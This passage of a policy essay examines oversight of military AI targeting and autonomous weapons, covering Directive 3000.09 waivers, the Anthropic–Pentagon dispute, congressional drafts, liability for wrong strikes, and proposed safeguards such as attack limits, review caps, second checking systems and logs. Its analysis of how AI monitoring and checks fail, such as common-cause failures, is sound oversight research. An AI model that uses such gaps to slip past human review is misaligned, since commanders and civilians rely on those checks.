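Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, if an uncrewed platform lost communications, its semi-autonomous weapons were not to select and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. This rule permits the first two kinds of behaviour in the table and excludes the others. The directive does not bind Ukraine or Russia, but the rule shows that a military can state the limit in one sentence and that engineers can test for it, for example by jamming a drone and hiding its target behind a barn.

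Claims that drones in Ukraine have attacked with no operator involved are hard to confirm. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had carried out a small number of such attacks, but the company had an interest in making its product sound advanced. Reports about Russia's V2U drone are similarly uncertain. Ukrainian leaders have discussed such weapons openly. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

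Jamming also makes strikes harder to investigate. When the link fails, the operator's video stops, and the explosion usually destroys whatever the drone recorded. Unless a second drone is filming, nobody may know whether the software kept tracking the marked vehicle or switched to the one beside it.

Forces can also counter jamming while keeping the operator's link to the drone. Both sides fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which jammers cannot block. The operator sees the target until impact and can steer the drone away. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees, so it will not replace terminal guidance everywhere. But its wide use is good evidence that there are alternatives to autonomy when radio links are jammed.

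### The missing comparison

In both the Iran war and Gaza, official procedure required a person to approve each target. That requirement alone is little evidence of how people reviewed targets in practice. Neither the United States nor Israel has published logs of those reviews or the error rates of its targeting systems in the field.

The Minab inquiry could have filled part of this gap. The American military had evidence about the strike almost immediately, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. Egypt Independent reported that an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine years of failures and several layers of possible missteps. In July, members of Congress called for the Pentagon to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand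 Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department planned to withhold them until after the November elections.

Even a complete report on Minab would describe only one strike. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer overall than human drivers. The comparison is fair in principle, but people can judge self-driving cars because companies and regulators count the miles driven and the crashes. The public does not know how many air strikes AI helped to plan or how many of those went wrong.

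An earlier American case shows how little information is public. In February 2024, US forces struck targets in Iraq after an attack on a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, then said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, says this was the first time the US military had publicly acknowledged such use in individual strikes. Local reports spoke of up to three civilian deaths, and the Department of Defense later admitted one civilian casualty. Nobody outside the military can tell whether AI suggested the target where that person was hit, or whether planners without AI would have done better.

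A useful comparison would need many strikes. If 1 percent of strikes planned without AI hit the wrong target, and 2 percent of those planned with AI did, an analyst would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The analyst would also have to compare strikes on similar targets, because a moving launcher is harder to identify than a runway, and forces may use AI mainly for the harder targets.

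The United States struck 5,500 targets in the first 12 days of the Iran war, enough to compare strikes nominated by AI with other strikes. Someone would have to record which nominations came from AI and investigate a sample of both kinds, including strikes that nobody complained about. The department now has fewer people for this work because Hegseth dramatically scaled back the office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians (Michigan Public, 2026).

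## Who can waive or change the rules, and who answers when they fail?

Hegseth was able to shrink an office that Congress had written into law. He can change the safeguards themselves more easily, because most of them are executive policy. The department wrote its own ethical principles, testing guidance and Directive 3000.09, and it can rewrite or drop them without a vote in Congress. No official can waive the law of war in the same way, but that law has no explicit rules on senior reviews, error rates or off switches.

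### Waivers for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense has the most direct power over Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter issued the first version as deputy secretary in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Kathleen Hicks signed the 2023 version. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of "urgent military need".

Suppose commanders want to use the launcher-hunting munition in search mode next week, and the department has never reviewed it. Basumallik and colleagues explain that any official who would normally have to approve the weapon can ask for a waiver. If the deputy secretary agrees, the munition can go to the field without those officials' review. A lawyer must still examine it and its users must still obey the law of war, but no senior official has to ask how often its software mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

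Some power to waive the rules is reasonable, because an enemy might field a drone that only an autonomous weapon can stop, and a full review could take too long. The risk is that an exception made for an emergency stays in force after the emergency ends.

Congress has responded with reporting requirements. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, including those with waivers.

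These duties require the department to tell Congress what it has done, but don't give Congress a chance to stop it first. Thirty days is also a long time in an air campaign. US forces hit 5,500 targets in the first 12 days of the Iran war. If the deputy secretary had waived a weapon's review on the first day, the department could lawfully have notified Congress 18 days after US forces reached that total.

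The later reporting also has a gap. The notice gives only a waiver's expected duration, so Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress also require an update when a waiver runs longer. Without one, a waiver could last for years, and the annual reports might not list waivers from earlier years.

The public knows even less than the committees do. In 2023, after the new directive took effect, reporters repeatedly asked whether any weapon had gone through its review process. A spokesperson answered that the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. That August, a senior official said the department had started the process but the details were classified. In 2019, by contrast, the department said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review.

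Without a published yearly count of reviews, refusals and waivers, outsiders can't tell whether the three officials have ever turned a weapon down. Secrecy about a particular weapon is easy to defend, because an enemy could use the details to prepare for it, but an enemy would probably gain little from the count.

### The January memo and the June memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy as a memo to staff, stating that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. The memo also set up a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute. Most safeguards on military AI fall into that category, although it is unclear whether the board could waive requirements in a directive that has its own waiver process.

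Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reads the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not law. On a plain reading, a use that breached the directive but no statute or treaty would therefore still be lawful, and a supplier bound by such terms would have no ground for refusing it.

Congress had struck a different balance a few weeks earlier. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act told the department to write security standards for AI, and to weigh the benefit of reducing the risks against the cost of slowing AI down. The act also required the department to set up a steering committee of senior officials by April 2026. The committee must draft policy on the most advanced AI, including "guardrails to maintain appropriate human decision-making", in the words of Basumallik and colleagues,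 and report by 31 January 2027. By the end of June 2026, no public material showed whether the department had met the April deadline.

President Trump then changed policy above the department's level. On 5 June he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of 2024 "and associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the framework Biden's White House issued with the memorandum, which barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. The framework also barred agencies from removing the human from decisions on using nuclear weapons. The rule on casualty estimates was one of the few American rules to cover targeting software, which Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't. The new memorandum calls for a classified annex, so similar rules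 may exist out of public view.

NSPM-11 also required Hegseth to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was supposed to make the department adopt AI deliberately and choose systems that respect the chain of command. The instruction doesn't mention human judgment, the central idea of the existing directive.

The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 directive seems to remain in force. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and the press was still citing the 2023 text in mid-September. If the department has issued a new version without announcing it, it should have briefed the committees under the 2024 reporting duty, but it doesn't have to tell anyone else.

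The administration justifies these changes mainly by arguing that earlier rules slowed the armed forces down. In its memorandum, the White House blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending too heavily on single suppliers. It argues that rivals went on building military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that Biden's memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The administration also says it is keeping control, because the new memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable and leaves commanders accountable.

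The complaint about single suppliers is fair, since a force that relies on one model can be left without a working one if it fails. The claim about accountability is weaker than it sounds, because the memorandum holds commanders accountable for "these obligations", and the obligations it has just listed concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans, not wrong strikes abroad. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, which is usual for such documents.

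Critics attacked the content and the timetable. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June that the compressed schedule raised serious questions about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he argued weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire, and that an ally might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy who knew this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego's argument should appeal to people who care mainly about winning wars, because it doesn't depend on concern for foreign civilians.

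On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the department is creating to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Such a command needs authorisation in law, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The officials planning it intend to consult Congress on its powers by the end of 2026 and to have it working by October 2027. According to their memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

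### Can a supplier's limits act as a safeguard?

If the government can rewrite its own rules, a limit that someone else controls might last longer. A dispute between Anthropic and the department tested that idea in early 2026. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted those limits removed, and Anthropic refused. In February and March the department took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the American company. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage or use for spying.

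Courts have since reached different results under two laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

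The government reasonably worries that if a company can disable a model during a battle, troops may die because of a decision by people whom no voter chose. NSPM-11 therefore directs agencies to make sure that no company can block or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. But a contract term that forbids use in autonomous weapons only lets the company complain, sue or decline to renew. It doesn't let the company stop a missile, so a government could accept such a term and still prohibit companies from disabling models remotely.

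Limits set by a supplier have some advantages. The company often knows better than its customer where its model fails, and a contract binds the department in a way that the department's own policy does not. The company's public refusal can also draw attention to a use that officials would rather not discuss.

But the department can usually switch suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational needs, and must report each one to two White House officials within 30 days. The exceptions suggest that the administration expects some agencies to have trouble replacing a supplier immediately.

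Anthropic's limits were also narrower than they appeared in the public argument. They covered fully autonomous weapons, but not decision-support systems such as Maven. A department that accepted both limits could still have used Claude to rank thousands of targets for reviewers who had a minute to check each one. A supplier could write a stricter term, perhaps one requiring independent evidence for every proposed target, but would have trouble enforcing it on a classified network, where it may not see how staff use the model. A supplier's refusal can delay a use or make it more expensive, but it is a poor substitute for a rule that binds the buyer whichever company it chooses.

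### Congress tries to put the rules into law

Only Congress can write such a rule into American statute, and in June 2026 several members tried. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee based its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act mainly on a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted the text. The committee also included much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Kelly wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force.

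The Senate draft accepts autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also write the directive's senior review into law, so no secretary could abolish it alone. Weapons would have to let operators supervise and stop them, include a fallback to manual control, and provide enough data to whoever is monitoring them. The department would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be the most useful of these requirements, because near misses are far more common than disasters and would show a pattern sooner.

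The House Armed Services Committee's draft took a lighter approach. Instead of setting the rules itself, it would have told the department to update its own policy within a year of the act. The new policy would have had to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The committee also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a separate framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

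| | Senate committee's draft | House committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who would write the detailed rules | Mostly Congress | Mostly the department, within a year |
| Standard for people | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" | Named people who authorise, supervise and end the use of force |
| Learning from failures | Repository that includes near misses | Programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |

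The Senate version would be much harder for a later secretary to undo. It would still not define "appropriate", and it doesn't directly address waivers, so Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether the deputy secretary would keep the power to grant them. The House version is weaker law, but its idea is more practical, because after a wrong strike the name of the person who authorised it helps an investigator more than a general duty of human responsibility does.

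House and Senate negotiators released a compromise text of the US defense bill on 8 December 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). It was still a bill the next day, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). It needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature to become law.

The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include several provisions on autonomy and testing. Section 113 covers standards for networked autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, and section 226 covers autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Section 212 deals with the operational test office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports". That section may be a response to the department's removal of those reports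 from the office's website. Section 217 covers a repository for test data and regional test centres, and section 234 covers a pilot programme on protecting the data that AI systems use.

None of the section headings in these two titles mentions human judgment over the use of force or the review of autonomous weapons. That doesn't settle whether negotiators kept the Senate's rules, because the House committee had put its own version much later, in Title XV. The Senate committee's short announcement doesn't mention the rules either. Until the president signs a bill that contains them, the review of autonomous weapons depends on the directive, and Congress's strongest power over it is the right to be told about waivers and changes after they are made.

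### What a commander must have known

Somebody may be liable for a wrong strike under existing law. But criminal liability usually depends on what that person knew or intended, and software can leave everyone in the process with an honest but mistaken belief.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, an attack on civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intentionally directed it at them. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a somewhat lower standard in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, accepting recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) but not carelessness. The UN mission applied the idea of recklessness to the school in Minab. The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, so American personnel would normally answer to American military courts. Those courts can also punish dereliction of duty,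 for which negligence is enough.

In the case of the munition in search mode, a commander's responsibility depends heavily on what he knew. Sent to watch a road with 100 passing lorries and no launcher, the munition had about a 39 percent chance of attacking at least one lorry. A commander who launched it knowing that figure would have a hard time denying recklessness. One who had seen a test report with one error in 200, and who reasonably expected two lorries on a desert track, would have a good defence even if the munition hit one. If nobody had measured the error rate, the commander could truthfully say that he knew of no particular danger.

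This creates a bad incentive, because ignorance can protect the people responsible for finding out. The duty to take feasible precautions partly counters this incentive. A force that could easily have tested the software, and chose not to, has probably breached that duty. But the force's breach does not by itself make the officer who launched the weapon guilty of a crime.

Under the usual standard, commanders are also criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew, or had reason to know, about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule is little help when an analyst approves a wrong target in good faith, because the analyst has committed no war crime for the commander to prevent or punish. A machine can't commit a crime either, so if a commander ignored repeated errors by his software, any liability would have to rest on his own recklessness.

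| Who might answer | What somebody would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The person who approved the strike | Intent to hit civilians or, before some courts, recklessness | Honest belief in the software's label |
| A superior | Knowledge, or reason to know, of subordinates' crimes | An honest mistake is not a war crime |
| The state | A breach of the law of war by its forces | Few courts can hear the case |
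| The supplier | A defective product | Protection for wartime combat in American law |

These obstacles predate AI. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The aircraft's targeting system had directed the crew to an empty field, and they attacked a nearby building that seemed to match the description they had been given. US Central Command announced in 2016 that it had disciplined 16 people. It brought no criminal charges, saying that nobody had intended to attack a hospital. If a faulty sensor and a vague description could lead to civilian deaths without criminal charges, a target list assembled from 179 data sources could easily do so too.

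### When the state answers instead

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. A 1907 Hague convention, to which the United States is a party, makes a warring state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. If the state breaks the rules of land warfare, it must pay compensation where the case calls for it. It can't escape responsibility by arguing that its software made the choice, since its forces chose to use the software.

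Somebody must still show that the forces broke the law. The law requires them to do what is feasible to verify targets, so a reasonable mistake is not a breach, however many people it kills. To judge whether a mistake was reasonable, an outsider would need records of the system's error rate, the warnings on the screen and the time each reviewer had, but governments keep those records secret.

When military systems fail, courts tend not to settle who is to blame. After the USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, no court ever decided what share of the blame belonged to the crew, the Navy or the designers of the ship's displays. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal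 responsibility. Relatives of some victims had also sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. An American appeals court rejected those claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because American law shields combat in wartime from such suits.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have asked whether autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame, even in principle. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm by machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. He argues that the programmers can't fairly take the blame if they warned the buyer that the weapon would make choices they could not predict. The commander can't either, because he doesn't control which targets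 the weapon selects. The machine can't be held responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument is strongest for the machines he had in mind, which are far more independent than today's loitering munitions. He compares them to child soldiers, who can act outside their commander's control but are not fully responsible for what they do. A munition that detects shapes like a launcher is closer to a mine with a camera. A commander who releases one over a busy road may not know which lorry it will hit, but he knows what kind of mistake it makes and could know how often. That seems enough to hold him responsible for taking the risk.

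Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue instead, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether somebody is to blame for each death. People accept that a well-built bridge may occasionally fail and kill someone without anyone having done wrong, but they expect an authority to have set a safety standard and the builders to have met it. On this view, governments have a duty to regulate the design and manufacture of autonomous weapons.

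This answers much of Sparrow's argument, but only if somebody sets the standard. If officials approve a munition for use on a road on the basis that it will misidentify no more than 1 lorry in 200, then an error rate of 1 in 20 means that the developer, the testers or the commander did something wrong, and an inquiry can find out which. If they approve it because its performance is "acceptable", an inquiry has no standard to judge anyone against, and the gap in responsibility comes more from the vague approval than from the machine.

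### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries about the opposite problem, that the wrong person will get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots without warning, but much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

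After a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy jet, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer, a recommendation Hawley thought unfair. AI-assisted targeting could expose every analyst in a targeting cell to the same treatment.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 target nominations are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors when they have enough time but only 20 percent when they are rushed. A commander who rushes them raises the number of wrong targets they approve from 10 to 40. The decision to rush caused 30 of those 40 wrong approvals, but the log lists a reviewer's name for each one. Investigators who look only at who approved each target will blame the reviewers for all 40.

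Sparrow's fear that nobody will be responsible and Elish's fear that the wrong person will be blamed can both come true after one strike. The reviewer might lose their career, while the people who set the pace, cut the training or bought the software without an error limit never have to explain their decisions.

### Does the chain of command already settle it?

Military officials tend to find this debate strange because they see a commander as responsible for everything his unit does, whatever equipment it uses. A Department of Defense official expressed this traditional position to NOTUS, saying that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. NSPM-11 also refers to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability".

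The tradition has some force. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had become confused about which console was steering the ship. US accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen controls had made such a mistake more likely. The Navy still held the captain responsible, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. It also removed the vice admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet after a series of accidents that summer. So a commander can be held responsible for an accident that a machine's confusing design helped cause, and so can officers far above him.

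Accountability was easier to establish in that case than it is after a mistaken air strike. The dead were American sailors, the Navy couldn't hide the damage, and civilian investigators published their findings. The Navy also knew who had been in command of the ship. In an AI-assisted strike, one agency may maintain the database, a company may update the model, and a headquarters on another continent may approve the target. These organizations aren't all in the same chain of command, and some are outside any chain of command.

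The traditional answer is also hard to apply when the commander at the top changed the rules. If a deputy secretary waives a weapon's review and the weapon then attacks a bus, the officer who launched it followed an approved procedure, and the deputy secretary made a policy decision that the directive allows. Military courts have no practical way to try a civilian official for such a decision. In most cases only the president, Congress or the voters could hold that official to account, and they would first have to know about the waiver.

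## Which stronger safeguards are proposed, and would they work at speed?

Punishing someone for a wrong strike comes too late for its victims, so most proposals for stronger safeguards apply before the attack. Diplomats at the United Nations have focused on limits for autonomous weapons. Other proposals would change how a headquarters checks the targets that software nominates. Every proposal must deal with at least one of the three problems of speed: too many nominations to check, too few seconds to react, and opposing machines that react to each other.

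### Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. By 2023 its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons was calling for limits on the weapons' target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), also lists a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself.

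Such limits suit cases where there is too little time for a person to approve each attack, because the commander makes the judgment beforehand. Suppose the launcher software, which mistakes 1 lorry in 200 for a launcher, controls a drone with ten missiles over a road with one launcher and 1,000 lorries. With no limit on attacks, the drone would hit the launcher and about five lorries. If it may attack only once before a person renews its permission, it can destroy at most one lorry, but it has only about a 20 percent chance of hitting the launcher. A commander who calculated this beforehand would probably not send the drone to that road.

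A limit on numbers would also slow a clash between two navies' uncrewed boats, because each boat would have to wait for orders after firing once, but it wouldn't prevent the first shot.

Under such a limit, some real targets escape, and an enemy who knows the limit can use it up with cheap decoys. A ship whose guns stopped after ten missiles would be defenceless against the eleventh. The limit therefore makes sense for weapons that search for targets to attack, but very little sense for those that protect a crew from incoming missiles. The December draft contains no figures, and its wording is only that states "should" take these measures.

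In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes a tighter limit on targets, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other targets may have become civilian objects again by the time a weapon finds them. Earlier drafts included such a restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

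Armies have a reason to resist the rule, because they move a lot of ammunition in ordinary lorries, which are lawful targets while carrying it. Under the rule, only weapons whose targets a person selects could attack those lorries, which seems an acceptable restriction near towns. The rule also limits only what a commander may set a weapon to search for, so the weapon could still mistake a crane lorry for a launcher.

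### Bans on attacking people and on unpredictable weapons

The ICRC also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", which resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat where these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects them to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the expert group, supports the same ban but accepts that states could leave it to later negotiations.

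Such weapons may already exist. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, has described a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years ago. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) quotes him as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. As a manufacturer, he has an interest in telling such a story. But if his account is accurate, the swarm had almost no limits on what it could target within that area, so a soldier trying to surrender there would have had no protection.

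A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would deprive armies of some defences, such as automatic guns that protect an outpost from an infantry assault at night. It would also have the odd result that a weapon could attack a tank with four people inside but not four soldiers standing next to it. This distinction makes more sense as a way to prevent misidentification than as a way to spare soldiers, because software can recognise a tank by its shape, but a person's shape reveals very little about whether they are a fighter, a medic or a farmer.

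The ban would not solve the problem of too many nominations. A state could sign it and still use a system such as Lavender, which only nominates people as targets, and spend 20 seconds reviewing each nomination.

The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons follows existing law more closely. The December draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The July draft added that a weapon's operation should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group's chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations had objected that these terms have no agreed meaning in the law of war (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

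The delegations have a point. Testers can predict how often the drone's software will misidentify a lorry, but not which lorries it will misidentify. Whether that makes the drone predictable depends on whether the road resembles the test conditions and on what error rate a state will accept, so a state that never specifies an acceptable rate can call almost any weapon predictable.

### Minimum review times and caps on nominations

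Steven Feldstein asks how long a meaningful review takes. One possible safeguard is a fixed minimum review time, which software could enforce by keeping the approval button inactive until the time has passed. Another is to cap the number of nominations each reviewer receives in an hour.

An hourly cap on reviews is harder to evade than a timer on each file, because a reviewer can open ten files at once and let all ten timers run out together. With a cap of six reviews an hour per person, 5,000 nominations a day would require about 833 hours of review, or 35 people on duty at any time and 105 over three shifts. A force with fewer reviewers would have to let some nominations expire and decide which ones reviewers see first. If software ranked them, its ranking would determine which nominations no one reviewed.

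Both rules address only the problem of too many nominations. They would make no sense for a ship with 15 seconds to respond to a missile, and would do harm if they delayed a strike on a launcher that will fire in four minutes. The rules therefore need an exception for urgent targets, but a headquarters under pressure could soon call most of its targets urgent. One remedy is to limit the exception to, for example, 5 percent of nominations a day and require a more senior commander to approve any beyond that.

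A minimum review time also doesn't give reviewers any additional means of checking a target. The American team in Kabul followed the wrong car for about eight hours, longer than any minimum anyone is likely to propose.

### Independent evidence and a second system

The bill that three members of Congress introduced in July 2026 would require a source other than AI to support each AI-generated target. Suppose 50 of 1,000 such targets are wrong, and the second source wrongly supports 10 percent of the wrong ones and fails to support 10 percent of the right ones. A commander who attacks only confirmed targets would then attack 5 wrong ones instead of 50, but would give up 95 of the 950 real ones. Staff can check a bridge or depot again the next day, but if the targets are mobile launchers, some of those 95 may fire in the meantime.

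The main objections to the rule are that it means giving up real targets and that it adds work for a cell that already has too much. Cloud or jamming can also leave a force with no second source. The rule best suits buildings and other fixed targets, where delay does little harm and old information is a common danger. For these targets, the second source should also have to be recent, because another document that repeated the 2010s description of the school in Minab would have confirmed the mistake.

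Software could do some of this checking. Jack Shanahan has suggested using AI as a second or third check. A second system could examine every nomination and send the doubtful ones to people. If it flagged 80 percent of the 50 wrong nominations and, by mistake, 10 percent of the 950 right ones, people would receive 135 nominations instead of 1,000. At half an hour each, three teams working around the clock could check them all in a day, compared with 21 teams for the full list. The software might also be fast enough to help a ship's crew by comparing a radar track with airline schedules before the guns fire.

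Ten wrong nominations would get past this filter, but only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors come from old entries in a database that both systems use. The second system would check those nominations against the same wrong entries and flag none of them. If it catches 80 percent of the other 20 errors, 34 wrong nominations get through. A third system using the same database would reduce that only to about 31. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding more systems that share the database can't bring the number below 30.

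Writing the second program separately does not fully solve the problem. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students each separately write a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran a million test cases and found that multiple programs failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain. The programmers had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task. Two image-recognition models trained on similar pictures might also share weaknesses, so enemy camouflage that fooled one could fool both.

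The second system should therefore have its own data and preferably answer a different question, such as whether school lists or recent images show signs of civilians. Testers should also measure how often both systems fail together, because they can't work that out from the separate error rates. Even a good second system creates a new risk that the remaining human reviewers will stop checking nominations that two machines have approved.

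### Logs, near misses and independent testers

A log of each review would record what was on the reviewer's screen, which evidence they opened, how long they took, and what they decided. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require weapons to record their own target selection, but a log of the human review would be at least as useful. It could have settled the dispute over Lavender's 20-second checks. It would also protect reviewers from unfair blame by showing how many nominations their commander gave them that hour.

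The logs would be cheap to store, since 5,000 reviews a day at 100 megabytes each would take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because an enemy who stole the logs would learn a great deal about the force's intelligence sources.

Logging how long reviewers keep each file open doesn't stop a wrong strike from going ahead. It is also an imperfect measure of attention, because reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open while they do something else. Testers could detect this by planting wrong target nominations and comparing the share each reviewer catches with the time logged.

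A shared record of incidents and near misses would help forces find a fault before it causes many deaths. Suppose a fault causes one wrong strike in 10,000, and a force makes 400 strikes a day. The first wrong strike would come after about 25 days on average. Near misses, such as a bad target nomination that a reviewer stops, could reveal the fault sooner. If the fault causes 20 near misses for each wrong strike, staff would see one about every 30 hours.

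In civil aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others since 1976. People who report their own unintentional mistakes gain some protection from penalties. Armed forces could set up a similar system, but they would probably share the reports only with close allies, because an enemy could use a list of a weapon's faults to defeat it. The December draft from the UN expert group is narrower, asking states to investigate incidents that may involve breaches of the law of war, which would leave out most near misses.

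An agreement between rivals might reduce the danger of opposing machines reacting to each other, which sharing with allies does not address. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other, and their navies met every year to discuss incidents. A similar agreement could stop uncrewed boats from switching on targeting radars near another navy's vessels. Each side would have to disclose a little about how its boats behave, but it would get more warning of an accidental war.

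Independent testing is an older idea, and the American office that does it has lost most of its staff. The UN drafts call for realistic testing but do not require anyone outside the programme to do it. At wartime pace, independent testers would be most useful for measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch at different workloads. A commander could then use the results to set the cap on nominations.

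Outside testing can delay urgent fixes during a war, as developers object. A force could reduce the delay by fielding an update immediately under tight limits, such as one attack per mission and no use near towns, and relaxing the limits as test results come in. Testers would need the authority to keep the limits in place if the results were bad.

### The UN talks

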